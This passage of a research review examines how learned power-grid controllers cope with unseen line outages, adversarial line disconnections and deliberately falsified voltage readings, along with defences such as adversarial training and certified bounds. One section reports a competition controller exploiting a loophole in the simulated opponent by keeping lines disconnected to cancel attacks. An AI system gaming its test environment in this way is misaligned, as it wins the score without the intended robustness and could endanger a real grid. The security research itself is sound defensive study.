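Here h(u, k) is the list of numbers describing node *u* after *k* rounds, and the sum runs over the nodes *v* connected to *u*. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After one round, a node's description includes information from its neighbours. After eight rounds, the number de Jong and colleagues used, it can include information from equipment eight connections away.

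All nodes share the same matrices, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the grid. When a line trips, the nodes at its two ends drop out of each other's sums, and the calculation uses the new layout without retraining. If the neural network also produces one output per node, it can run on a grid of any size.

Some designs lose this last advantage. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) average the descriptions of all nodes and pass the result to an ordinary neural network. That network picks from a list of switching actions made for one grid.

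The design of the graph also matters. In the usual graph, edges join equipment on the same busbar and the two ends of each line. Two loads on different busbars of one substation then look as unrelated as two loads at opposite ends of the grid, although a single switching action could connect them. De Jong and colleagues added a second type of edge, with its own weights, joining equipment on different busbars of the same substation.

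Policies that use a graph do not always outperform an ordinary network. Degenkolb and colleagues compared ten graphs, training and testing the policies on the same 14-bus grid. The graph policies completed between 86.7% and 96.7% of the test episodes on average, and an ordinary network completed 92.9%, beating four of the ten. The simplest graph, with one node per active busbar, did best. The graph with the extra edge type completed 93.3%, compared with 96.2% for the usual graph, the reverse of de Jong and colleagues' ranking. A possible reason is that the design ends in an ordinary network. De Jong and colleagues suggest that ordinary layers make up for the missing edges.

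### Two outages left out of training

De Jong and colleagues ran the most informative test of unseen layouts, also on a 14-bus grid. They trained neural networks to copy the switching decisions of expert programs that simulate the possible actions and choose the best. The networks were trained on data from the complete grid and six layouts with one line out, then tested on two other single-line outages.

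The researchers measured how often each network chose the expert's action and how many simulated days it could run the grid without a blackout under random line outages. They also trained a separate graph network on the two outages the other networks had not encountered.

| Controller | Matches expert, familiar layouts | Matches expert, unseen layouts | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, unseen outages |
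|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Usual graph network | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Graph network with extra edge type | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Same graph network, trained on the two outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |
| No action at all | – | – | 46.6% | 54.2% |

On the unseen layouts, the ordinary network lost more than half of its accuracy, while the better graph network lost 13 percentage points. The network trained on these layouts reached 80.7% accuracy, so the layouts were not especially hard to learn.

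Measured by completed days, though, both graph networks did slightly better with unseen outages than with familiar ones. The unseen outages were milder, since a controller that never acted completed 54.2% of the days with them and only 46.6% with the familiar outages. A fairer comparison is with the network trained on the two outages that the others had not seen. It failed on 7.3% of the days, whereas the better graph network failed on 12.0% and the ordinary one on 16.3%. Part of its lead may come from specialisation, because it had to learn only two layouts instead of seven.

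Accuracy fell more than the number of completed days did, because a wrong prediction is often harmless. De Jong and colleagues point out that several actions may relieve the same overload.

In another test, the controllers simulated each action before carrying it out and did nothing if it would overload a line. With unseen outages, this raised the share of completed days from 83.7% to 87.9% for the ordinary neural network and from 88.0% to 91.5% for the better of the two graph networks. When the strongest expert program also took over whenever a line was overloaded, all three neural networks completed between 94.5% and 95.7% of the days, so the choice among them made little difference with that much simulation.

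The graph network took about 4 milliseconds per decision alone and 16 milliseconds with the check, compared with 4.7 seconds for the expert program. But the check calculates only the power flows after an action. A check on emergency load shedding would have to simulate voltages and motors over the following seconds.

### Graph networks for load shedding

Several groups have applied graph networks to emergency control. Hossain, Huang and Huang found that a graph-based policy learned faster and controlled voltage better than an ordinary one when the layout of the 39-bus grid changed (*Graph Convolutional Network-Based Topology Embedded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Stability Control*, 2021). Pei, Yang and colleagues designed a graph-based method because existing load-shedding methods adapt poorly to new layouts (*An emergency control strategy for undervoltage load shedding of power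 system*, 2023).

*Graph-Based Topological Embedding and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Voltage Control* (2025) addresses delayed voltage recovery. It treats each bus as a graph node described by its most recent voltages, and the policy can shed any share of load within its limits. The paper reports better voltage recovery with less load shedding on the 39-bus grid, and robust control when the layout changes.

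In *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Deep Reinforcement Learning for Post-Contingency Grid Emergency Voltage Control*, Zhang and Yue (2024) divide the grid into areas and give each its own graph-based controller, which needs only local voltages once in service. They argue that ordinary neural networks generalise poorly between areas with different layouts because they ignore each area's structure.

These results suggest that graphs help, but beating an ordinary neural network on a changing grid does not show how much performance a policy loses on an unseen layout. Measuring that loss requires testing the same policy on familiar and unseen layouts, with a reference for their difficulty, as in the 14-bus study. The fall from 78.5% to 65.1% in that study shows that graph-based policies can lose significant performance on an unseen layout, although a survey, *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power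 Grids* (2024), concludes that they cope with deleted equipment or a different grid structure without significant drops.

Yamashita and Yu are less optimistic in *Meta-Learning-based Power System Security Assessment under Topology Changes*. They warn that graph networks often perform worse on unseen or rare layouts, because a real grid has too many layouts to train on them all. Their own graph network predicts how far the frequency will fall after a generator trips, as one of six categories. It does not control the grid, but it deals with events that develop within seconds.

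One study used three layouts of a 14-bus grid, training on two and testing on the third, in all three combinations. Accuracy on the unseen layout averaged 77%, ranging from 73% to 84%. Adding 30 labelled examples from the new layout to ordinary training raised the average to 84%. Meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt from a few examples, raised it to 87%, so most of the improvement came from the examples rather than the training method.

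Each example comes from a simulation. Grid operators already run such simulations every few minutes, so they could supply examples after a planned change of layout. This would not help when protection has just disconnected a line to clear a fault, because the controller has to act before anyone can simulate the new layout.

A graph-based emergency controller also needs information about which line has been lost. If the message from the circuit breaker arrives late, the policy will use the old graph for the first moments after the fault. Al-Refai and colleagues' generator controllers likewise depended on information about the new network.

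### How competition winners handled line outages

The best-known test of learned controllers under line outages uses agents from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. An agent operates a simulated transmission grid in five-minute steps. It can move equipment between busbars and change generator output, and the run ends early if the grid blacks out.

In 2021, Pan and colleagues tested the winning agents of two 2020 competitions, the KAIST-agent and the PARL-agent, by disconnecting lines while the agents operated the grid. The outages were either random or chosen by an adversary, a second neural network trained to minimise the agent's reward. The adversary could disconnect a line at most once every 50 steps, or about four hours, and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

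A full run lasted 864 steps, or three days. On a grid of 36 substations, the KAIST-agent survived an average of 738 steps without attacks, 55 with random outages and 35 with the learned adversary. The PARL-agent survived 864 steps without attacks, 104 with random outages and 7 with the learned adversary. A run that ends before step 50 can include only one attack, so losing a single well-chosen line was often enough to cause a blackout.

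The KAIST-agent lasted longer on a 14-bus grid, where its average fell from 813 steps to 343 with random outages and to 160 with learned ones.

Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against their own copy of the KAIST-agent and then used it to attack the NANYANG-agent, which had come third in one of the competitions. The NANYANG-agent's survival fell from 451 steps to 98, so keeping its code secret would not have protected it. Good performance on an intact grid also did not imply resilience. The KAIST-agent survived much longer than the NANYANG-agent without attacks, but against an adversary trained on the NANYANG-agent, it survived 118 steps while the NANYANG-agent survived 186.

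The study does not show how a simple rule or a search by simulation would have performed under the same attacks. The drops therefore reflect both a grid that became harder to operate and agents that handled it badly. Retraining shows that the agents could have avoided many of the early blackouts.

Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST-agent for 100 rounds without attacks and then for another 100 rounds with one type of attack. In principle, the agent and the adversary should keep improving against each other, so that training solves

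max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′)

where θ and θ′ are the weights of the agent and the adversary, and J is the agent's expected reward. Earlier research had found that this converges slowly and does not make agents more robust, so they kept the adversary fixed and trained only the agent. The table gives the average number of steps that each version survived in a separate set of tests.

| Outages used in retraining | Test without outages | Test with random outages | Test with learned outages |
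|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Random, with heavily loaded lines more likely | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Retraining with the learned adversary raised survival under its attacks from 46 steps to 333. Survival under random outages also rose, from 65 steps to 308, so the agent had not simply memorised which lines the adversary attacks most often. The agent also completed every run that had no attacks. Retraining with random outages did not help against the learned adversary. The agent survived 24 steps, which is if anything worse than the 46 before retraining.

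One plausible reason is that random outages waste training time. In an example on the 14-bus grid, Pan and colleagues note that a random outage typically overloads no line, whereas the adversary found a line whose loss overloaded three others. Harmless faults cause a similar problem in training load-shedding policies.

In runs meant to last three days, the retrained agent still blacked out after little more than a day on average. It was also tested against the same kind of adversary used in its training. A new adversary trained against the improved agent might have found other weaknesses, but Pan and colleagues left that test to later work.

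These agents manage line overloads, which usually develop over minutes, and their simulator calculates a steady power flow every five minutes. It does not represent stalled motors or voltages that change within a second. The results therefore apply to emergency load shedding only by analogy. They suggest that a policy can do very well on an intact grid and fail when the grid loses one line, and that the choice of training outages matters, but the size of the drops in performance does not indicate how much a load-shedding policy's performance would drop.

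### A safety check on unseen grids

Malik (2026) claims in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that a safety check based on simulation allows a policy to run on unseen grids without retraining. A high-level policy proposes either disconnecting one line or doing nothing. The safety check, called a shield, simulates the next step and replaces the proposal with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

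In 20 tests on the 14-bus grid with a forced line outage, a plain policy survived an average of 50 of the 200 steps. With the shield it survived 158, and the full controller, which combined the high-level policy with the shield, survived all 200.

The plain policy with the shield reached an average peak loading of 114% of a line's limit, which contradicts the paper's presentation of safety as guaranteed whatever the policy proposes. The shield can reject a harmful action, but its only alternative is to do nothing, which doesn't help if the grid is heading for an overload anyway.

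Malik then ran controllers trained on the 14-bus grid on a much larger one. The full controller again survived all 200 steps, and the paper concludes that neither the high-level policy nor the shield is enough alone. But the comparison on this grid does not support that conclusion:

| Version | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 200 | 88% |
| Shield only | 200 | 91% |
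| High-level policy only | 200 | 98% |
| High-level policy and shield | 200 | 87% |

Every version survived to the end, and the plain policy's peak loading was only one percentage point higher than the full controller's. The forced outages were part of the 14-bus tests, so the large grid may have been easy to run for 200 steps (less than 17 hours). A controller that never acted would have been a useful baseline, but the paper includes none for this grid.

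The paper also does not explain how its policy, an ordinary network with one possible action per line, can run on a grid with more lines. It gives the large grid 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but 59 lines cannot connect 118 buses. It still contains a drafting note about replacing two figures. The results show that some version of the controller ran on a larger grid, but not that the shield or the hierarchy made this possible.

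### Learned policies beside search and simulation in 2026

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared learned policies with tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and follows the most promising ones, on the 14-bus competition grid. The best version of tree search survived 98.4% of the steps in four-week runs, compared with 91.8% for the best policy without search and 10.5% for doing nothing.

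A neural network guided the search in most versions but contributed little. One version without learned guidance survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps and needed less training than a comparable version with guidance, which survived 7,250. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and physical rules may matter more for controlling a grid than the learned policy does.

Learned policies fail sooner on larger grids with forced outages. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained policies on three grids and tested them on five unseen week-long runs of 2,017 steps per grid. A plain policy survived an average of 1,679 steps on the 14-bus grid and 1,391 on a 36-substation grid. On a 118-bus grid, where an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, it survived an average of 113 steps.

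Dogoulis and Cordy improved on this with a graph network that predicts the highest line loading after each possible action. On the 118-bus grid, their controller narrows 73,357 actions to the 512 with the lowest predicted loading, and a policy then chooses among them. The controller survived all 2,017 steps on the smallest grid, 1,774 on the middle one and 435 on the largest. LJN, a specialised controller based on an earlier competition winner, survived 718 steps on the largest grid. LJN's lead may come partly from the rules, because Dogoulis and Cordy allowed their controller only one switching action at a time, while the benchmark permits several.

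Krame Kadurha and colleagues achieved much better results on the 118-bus grid without any learned policy. Their controller uses optimisation and quick approximations to find promising actions, then simulates the next ten minutes under each one before choosing. It can also adjust generators, renewable output and storage, whereas the version of LJN in the other study could only switch equipment, so the results are not directly comparable. In the final test of a 2026 competition, the controller completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios.

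The controller also exploited a loophole in the simulated opponent, which cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it can target there is already out of service. To block attacks, the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region when the grid could spare it. On a real grid, this would not prevent other outages and could make them more dangerous.

In a separate test on 764 local scenarios, most of the controller's success did not depend on the loophole. When it could open these lines, the controller completed 706 scenarios and faced only 62 attacks. When the researchers stopped it from opening them, it faced 2,378 attacks, about three per scenario, and still completed 679. A do-nothing baseline completed 152.

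Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve results, and the best network for ranking actions only matched their hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They note that these findings apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

Simulation works well on new layouts because the layout is one of its inputs. When a line trips, the controller removes it from the model and recalculates the power flows, so it needs no training on the new layout. The competition version chose some of its candidate actions using approximations based on the original layout, because of how the code interacted with the competition platform. It still performed well, probably because it checked those actions in a full power-flow simulation of the current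 grid.

The simulation still needs an accurate model and enough time. In the competition, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, which is ample for five-minute steps. Emergency load shedding leaves far less time and needs a more detailed simulation, which made MPC too slow on the 300-bus grid. Speed is therefore still a good reason to use a learned policy after a fault, if the policy still works once protection has disconnected the faulted line.

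## What happens when the measurements are wrong, by accident or on purpose?

A policy that is well prepared for a fault can still respond badly to it if the voltage readings are wrong. In published tests, small random errors have usually done little harm, and missing readings have sometimes done more. Errors chosen to mislead a policy can stop it from shedding the load it should. In the most relevant test, on the 39-bus grid, such errors raised the share of time voltages spent below the required recovery curve from 0.7% to between 27% and 39%. The test assumed an attacker who could rewrite the readings, had a copy of the policy, and did not have to keep the readings consistent with the physics of the grid.

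### Noise, missing readings and faulty sensors

Huang and colleagues added random errors of 1% to the measurements in two of their 2019 experiments. In the braking task, the learned policy scored higher than the older table-based controller in every noisy test, though this does not show how much the noise lowered either controller's score. In the load-shedding episode with a fault at bus 3, they report that the noise did not affect the policy's decisions.

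This is plausible because the noise is so small. At 0.95 p.u., a 1% error is about 0.01 p.u., a fifth of the gap between the 0.9 and 0.95 p.u. requirements, so it rarely makes a clear violation look like a recovery. The policy also receives ten snapshots at once, so random errors partly average out. And because it can only shed nothing or 20% at each bus, a small error changes its decision only when two options score almost the same.

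Neural networks that assess voltage stability also tolerate noise well. They use data from phasor measurement units, sensors that take synchronised readings many times a second. *PMU measurements based short-term voltage stability assessment of power systems* (2023) tested noise of about 0.3%, 1% and 3% of the signal. Accuracy was 98.5% without noise and at least 97.2% with it. Accuracy fell more with 1% noise than with 3%, so part of the drop is probably chance. In *A Deep-Learning Intelligent System Incorporating Data Augmentation for Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment* (2021), accuracy stayed above 99% at the same three noise levels. These networks only classify the state of the grid, so their mistakes do not affect later measurements as a controller's would.

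*A Graph Policy Network Approach for Volt-Var Control in Power Distribution Systems* (2021) found that missing readings can be worse than noisy ones for two learned policies that adjust voltage-regulating equipment on local networks. A likely reason is that some value has to replace a missing reading, and that value can mislead the controller. A zero looks like a total voltage collapse, while a copy of the last good reading makes the grid look healthy just as a fault begins.

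Justin and Paternain tested how missing data affects load shedding on the 68-bus grid. In their frequency scheme, a separate classifier labels the grid safe or unsafe after each round of shedding, and shedding stops once the label is safe. They removed the data from a quarter of the buses and compared five types of classifier.

With complete data, a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, labelled 85.4% of the test conditions safe after shedding. With missing data, that share rose to 99.0%, while a convolutional neural network's share fell from 82.0% to 53.7%. A classifier that wrongly labels conditions safe stops the shedding too early, and one that wrongly labels them unsafe disconnects customers needlessly. The paper also gives the share of conditions that a full simulation found safe, but these figures are identical to those for complete data, so they do not show how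 many conditions were safe when readings were missing.

A graph neural network's result hardly changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%, and Justin and Paternain conclude that missing data do not affect it. However, their network uses a summary collected at one bus, covering that bus and others at most two lines away. Many of the missing readings probably came from outside this area, in which case the network would not have used them anyway.

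Having few sensors from the start is a milder problem than losing some in service. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (2024), performance fell only slightly as the number of measured buses decreased, but those policies had been trained with the reduced set of measurements.

Real communication failures can also combine several errors, so *Enhancing the Tolerance of Voltage Regulation to Cyber Contingencies* models missing data, noise and delay together when designing a graph-based policy for local networks. Delay is especially serious in an emergency, because a policy whose readings arrive 0.3 seconds late would base its first three decisions after a fault on pre-fault data.

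Tests with random noise reveal little about how a controller handles a miscalibrated sensor. A sensor that reads 3% too high shows 0.95 p.u. when the voltage is 0.92, and averaging over ten snapshots does not remove the error because it is the same in each one. Since policies usually bring each bus only just above the recovery curve, even a small constant error can leave a bus below it.

### Why chosen errors do more harm than random ones

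Suppose a policy reads 154 voltages, as on the 300-bus grid, and uses their weighted sum to decide what share of the load to shed at one bus. Suppose also that an error of 0.01 p.u. in any one reading changes that share by 0.2 percentage points, up or down.

If every reading is wrong by 0.01 p.u. in a random direction, most of the resulting shifts in the decision cancel, and the typical total is 0.2 × √154, or about 2.5 percentage points. If errors of the same size all push the decision the same way, the total is 0.2 × 154, or about 31 points. The policy can shed between 0 and 20% of the load at a time, so a 31-point shift could turn the largest possible action into no action.

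For *n* equally important readings, the chosen errors have √n times the effect of typical random ones. They can also keep pushing the policy in the same direction over time. Random errors change at every decision, so the policy can correct a resulting mistake a tenth of a second later.

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but for small errors it behaves approximately like one. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, write the change in a policy's action as

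Δa ≈ J · δ

where δ is the list of measurement errors and the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each action to each reading. They note that these sensitivities can be very large in a deep network. Training gives the policy no reason to keep them small unless the training measurements contain errors.

The example also suggests that extra measurements help against noise but give an attacker more readings to falsify. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), controllers that shared more information kept more of their performance when the voltage readings contained random noise.

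### Errors of up to 5% in voltage regulation

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compares random measurement errors with deliberately chosen ones. The controllers it tests adjust generators and energy storage to limit energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, which is ordinary voltage regulation rather than emergency control.

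The researchers trained two policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), and compared them with model predictive control (MPC), which used a simplified model of the grid. The attacker could see the measurements and the controller's responses to them, but did not know the controller's weights. The errors could not exceed 5% of the normalised measurements. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over 200 test samples, and values closer to zero are better.

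| Grid | Controller | Accurate data | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | MPC | −0.67 ± 0.9 | −0.71 ± 0.9 | −0.73 ± 0.9 |
| 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 ± 1.2 | −3.11 ± 4.2 | −5.91 ± 5.0 |
| 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 ± 0.6 | −0.76 ± 1.1 | −3.06 ± 1.4 |
| 39 buses | MPC | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
| 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
| 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

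On the 39-bus grid, deliberately chosen measurement errors lowered the PPO policy's average score by 12.5 points and the A2C policy's by 6.8, but MPC's by only 1.0. The wide standard deviations show that the harm varied greatly from sample to sample, but the drop in the averages is still clear. If the 200 samples were independent, the PPO policy's mean of −15.44 has a standard error of about 0.9.

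On the 6-bus grid, both learned policies did better than MPC when the data were accurate, but worse than MPC when the data contained errors of either kind. Random errors alone lowered the PPO policy's performance by about three points.

On the larger grid, random measurement errors unexpectedly improved the PPO policy's reward from −2.91 to −1.72. With accurate data, the policy scored much worse than MPC, so it may have been poor enough for random changes to help. If so, some of its weakness under deliberately chosen errors may also reflect poor training rather than a general property of learned controllers.

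In one 6-bus example, false readings led the PPO policy to charge a battery during peak demand, and a line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours. Other actions barely changed. On the 39-bus grid, the errors had almost no effect on the power output the A2C policy chose at two generator buses.

Chen and colleagues also tested a policy for the power-network competition. It survived an average of 17.9 steps with accurate data, 14.4 with random errors and 4.9 with deliberately chosen errors. These figures are weak evidence because the policy did not last long even with accurate data, and because the paper reports an impossible standard deviation, 495 steps, for the random-error test. For 200 runs with a mean of 14.4 steps, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 204.

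### False readings during emergency load shedding

The most direct evidence comes from *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022), which tested load shedding on the 39-bus grid with the simulator that Huang and colleagues published. The policies take as input the voltages at four buses and the remaining load at the three buses where they can shed load.

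The main policy used the soft actor-critic algorithm and could shed any share of the load up to a limit. The attacker had a copy of this policy and could alter its measurements while it was running, but not the policy or the grid.

Wan, Zeng and Sun compared two groups of five methods for choosing false readings. Methods in the first group aim only to disturb the policy's decision, while those in the second aim to make it shed no load. All ten methods changed the readings by the same average amount. They also tested two defences, one that replaces suspicious readings and one that rearranges them. The table gives the range of results for each group. "Time below curve" is the share of time that voltages spent below the required recovery curve.

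| Measurements | Result | No defence | Replacing readings | Swapping readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mean reward | −2,301 | −2,415 | −2,415 |
| Accurate | Time below curve | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| False, no specific aim | Mean reward | −5,719 to −9,539 | −5,171 to −7,652 | −3,975 to −7,024 |
| False, no specific aim | Time below curve | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% to 0.8% |
| False, aimed at preventing shedding | Mean reward | −17,202 to −27,158 | −2,595 to −8,709 | −2,779 to −11,904 |
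| False, aimed at preventing shedding | Time below curve | 26.9% to 39.4% | 0.7% to 15.9% | 3.2% to 17.7% |

Measurement errors without a specific aim made the reward two to four times as bad but hardly affected voltage recovery. The lost reward probably came mostly from unnecessary load shedding. Errors aimed at preventing load shedding made the reward about ten times as bad on average and left the voltage low for long periods.

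It is less clear how small these errors were. The paper gives an average change of 0.060. If this means 0.06 p.u. per reading, a bus at 0.90 p.u. could appear to be at 0.96, which meets the final requirement of the recovery criterion. Almost any controller would shed too little load if its readings wrongly showed that the voltage had recovered.

Wan, Zeng and Sun did not report how relays or MPC would have performed with the same false readings. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* argues that learned controllers are inherently susceptible, unlike traditional model-based ones, because they depend heavily on real-time observations. But relays and MPC also act on measurements. Chen and colleagues' comparison supports the view that learned policies are more sensitive, but only in slower voltage regulation. The size of the difference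 in emergency load shedding is unknown.

### Attacks without a copy of the policy

Wan, Zeng and Sun tested whether keeping a policy secret would protect it. They fed the false readings designed for the main policy to two others, a PPO policy and a deep Q-network that could shed either nothing or 20% of the load at each bus.

The readings still made the reward 3.7 times as bad on average for the PPO policy and 8.5 times as bad for the deep Q-network, and increased the time below the recovery curve by 15 and 27 percentage points, respectively. Keeping a policy secret gave similarly little protection when Pan and colleagues trained an adversary on one policy and used it to disconnect lines under another. However, the three load-shedding policies used the same grid and measurements, so they probably responded more alike than policies that two utilities had developed separately.

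It is unclear whether limiting a policy's choice of actions makes it safer. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied controllers that charge and discharge a battery in a building. With the same learning algorithm, false readings had about three quarters less effect when the controller used fixed action levels instead of continuous ones. In the load-shedding tests, however, performance fell more for the policy with fixed levels than for the continuous PPO policy, though their different learning algorithms could explain this.

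### Correcting suspicious readings

The defences that Wan, Zeng and Sun tested use the policy's recent history. They are based on the assumptions that an attacker mainly changes the latest readings, because these influence the decision most, and that genuine readings change little from one moment to the next. One defence replaces the latest set of readings with the past set that differs from it most, and the other swaps the two sets.

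Both defences reduced the harm, but neither eliminated it. With the replacement method, the time below the recovery curve was 0.7% under one of the five attacks aimed at preventing shedding and 15.9% under another. The paper also reports that replacement kept this figure below 5% when the defence was active at every step, which suggests that it was active only part of the time for the higher values in the main results.

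With accurate data, both defences made the reward about 5% worse. The effect could be larger with the defence always on, because it relies on readings changing slowly, which they don't when a fault begins. The past readings that differ most from the latest ones may then be healthy voltages from before the fault, and the policy would receive these instead of the true, low voltages.

An attacker who knows about the defence might also adapt to it. Wan, Zeng and Sun argue that adapting would weaken the attack, and that applying the defence at random times would make it harder to evade, but they report no test of either claim.

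### Training on false readings

Instead of correcting the readings, designers can include errors in training. The policy then learns to maximise its reward under the worst errors within a size limit ε:

max over θ of E[ min over δ of R(θ, δ) ], with every error in δ no larger than ε

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, and R is the total reward when the policy receives measurements with errors δ. In practice, the algorithm uses an approximate method to find harmful errors and mixes them into training.

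Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested how wrong measurements affect policies that adjust solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators once an hour on a 123-bus local network. They trained one policy on accurate readings, one on readings with errors from a single quick calculation, and one on readings with errors from a repeated search. The voltage errors could reach 0.1 p.u., and each test covered 50 simulated days.

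| Training | Reward, accurate data | Reward, quick errors | Reward, searched errors | Voltage violations, quick errors | Voltage violations, searched errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate readings | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Quick errors | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| Searched errors | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the errors found by search eliminated the violations in both attack tests. With accurate data, the policy trained this way also earned a slightly higher reward than the ordinary one. This may be partly because the ordinary policy was not very good. It learned more slowly than the others and caused 650 violations even when all its readings were correct.

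The ordinary policy's results also show that reward and error size are poor measures of danger. The searched errors lowered its reward less than the quick errors did but caused almost twice as many violations. They were also smaller, with 44% of altered readings reaching the size limit, compared with 92% for the quick errors.

Surprisingly, the policy could keep voltages within 5% of nominal even when its readings might be wrong by 10%. It may have learned to rely less on voltage. Its inputs also included the batteries' charge and the equipment's previous settings, which the attacker could not alter. The usual load-shedding policy reads only voltages and remaining load, so it has much less other information to use.

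Dini and colleagues applied a similar method to frequency control on the 39-bus grid, where three controllers each manage one area. They first added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 to two measurements in one area, the frequency deviation and the power exchanged with neighbouring areas. The errors severely disturbed that area's controller and also affected the other two areas. The disturbance continued for several seconds after the errors stopped, because one of the controller's inputs is a running total of past deviations.

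The researchers then retrained all three policies for 100 episodes with measurement errors chosen to do the most harm. The retrained policies kept frequency deviations small when all three areas had random errors at once, and with accurate data they behaved much like the original policies. These results depended on careful tuning of the size of the training errors and the length of retraining. Because the test used random errors, it does not show how the retrained policies would handle the worst case.

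Two other studies also trained policies against false readings. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that this training further reduced the harm to their battery controllers. *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to strengthen frequency controllers against an attacker with limited capabilities.

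This protection may have a larger drawback in emergency load shedding. If a reading can be wrong by 0.06 p.u., a displayed voltage of 0.96 p.u. could mean that the bus has recovered or that it is still at 0.90. A policy trained for the worst case would have to shed load in both situations, so it would disconnect customers unnecessarily when its sensors were working properly. Chung and Zhang's hourly voltage control does not involve deciding whether to shed load, so their result gives little indication of how large this drawback would be.

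### Certified bounds

A controller can perform well under several attacks and still be vulnerable to a more harmful one. A certified bound rules this out, within its assumptions, because it is a proof that no measurement error below a certain size can change a neural network's output by more than a stated amount.

In the invented example with 154 voltages, the bound is that errors of 0.01 p.u. can shift the decision by at most 31 percentage points. To guarantee a shift of no more than 2 points, every reading must be accurate to within 0.00065 p.u., about a fifteenth of the 1% noise that Huang and colleagues used. A correct bound can therefore require too much accuracy to be useful, unless training has made the policy less sensitive to its inputs.

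Calculating a bound for a deep neural network is much harder. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes two approaches from earlier research. One draws many random samples around a measurement to estimate how far the measurement can change before the network's classification changes, but it can miss rare exceptions. The other, randomised smoothing, bases its answer on many noisy copies of the same input, which turns a classifier that works well under random noise into one with certified robustness.

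Smoothing also makes it harder for the policy to respond differently to similar voltages. With noise of 0.05 p.u., the noisy copies of a 0.90 p.u. reading overlap heavily with those of a 0.95 p.u. reading, although the recovery criterion treats these voltages differently. Nor does a bound on one decision guarantee that the voltage recovers. The policy makes ten decisions a second, and each changes the grid, so a guarantee for the whole emergency would also have to cover the grid's response.

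### How realistic is the threat?

An attacker must change the readings before they reach the policy. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that this requires less access than taking over the controller itself. According to Dini and colleagues, operators usually encrypt the commands from the control centre to generators but are less likely to encrypt the link from the sensors to the centre. This matters because an attacker who could send false commands would not need to deceive the policy.

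The number of sensors depends on the design. The 39-bus policies of Wan, Zeng and Sun read voltages at only four buses, whereas the 300-bus policy of Huang and colleagues reads 154. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a central controller needs long communication links and can become ineffective if one of those links, or the control centre, fails or is attacked. Local controllers avoid these links but, like relays, do not coordinate with one another.

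To prevent a recovery, an attacker must also have access when a fault occurs and have the false readings ready before the policy's next decision. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an attacker who did not know the controller's weights took up to half a second to prepare the readings, which is too slow for a policy that decides every tenth of a second. Wan, Zeng and Sun, who had a copy of the policy, needed less than 0.08 seconds.

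Chen and colleagues call the threat a real concern and cite a demonstration in which Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, made a generator lose synchronism by manipulating protective relays. The demonstration shows that a cyberattack can endanger grid equipment, but because the laboratory manipulated the relays themselves, it is not evidence that false measurements can mislead a learned policy on a working grid.

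Grid operators already check their data. Control centres use state estimation, which combines measurements with a model of the grid to estimate its state. Bad-data detection then compares each reading with the value this estimate implies. If meters show 40 and 60 megawatts flowing into a bus and 130 flowing out, at least one reading must be wrong.

Conventional state estimation works well against a single faulty sensor, but false readings that agree with one another can go undetected. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (2023) describes several such attacks, and the 2024 paper on certification cites one that also evaded detectors based on deep learning. State estimation also assumes that the grid is in a steady state, which it is not in the seconds after a fault.

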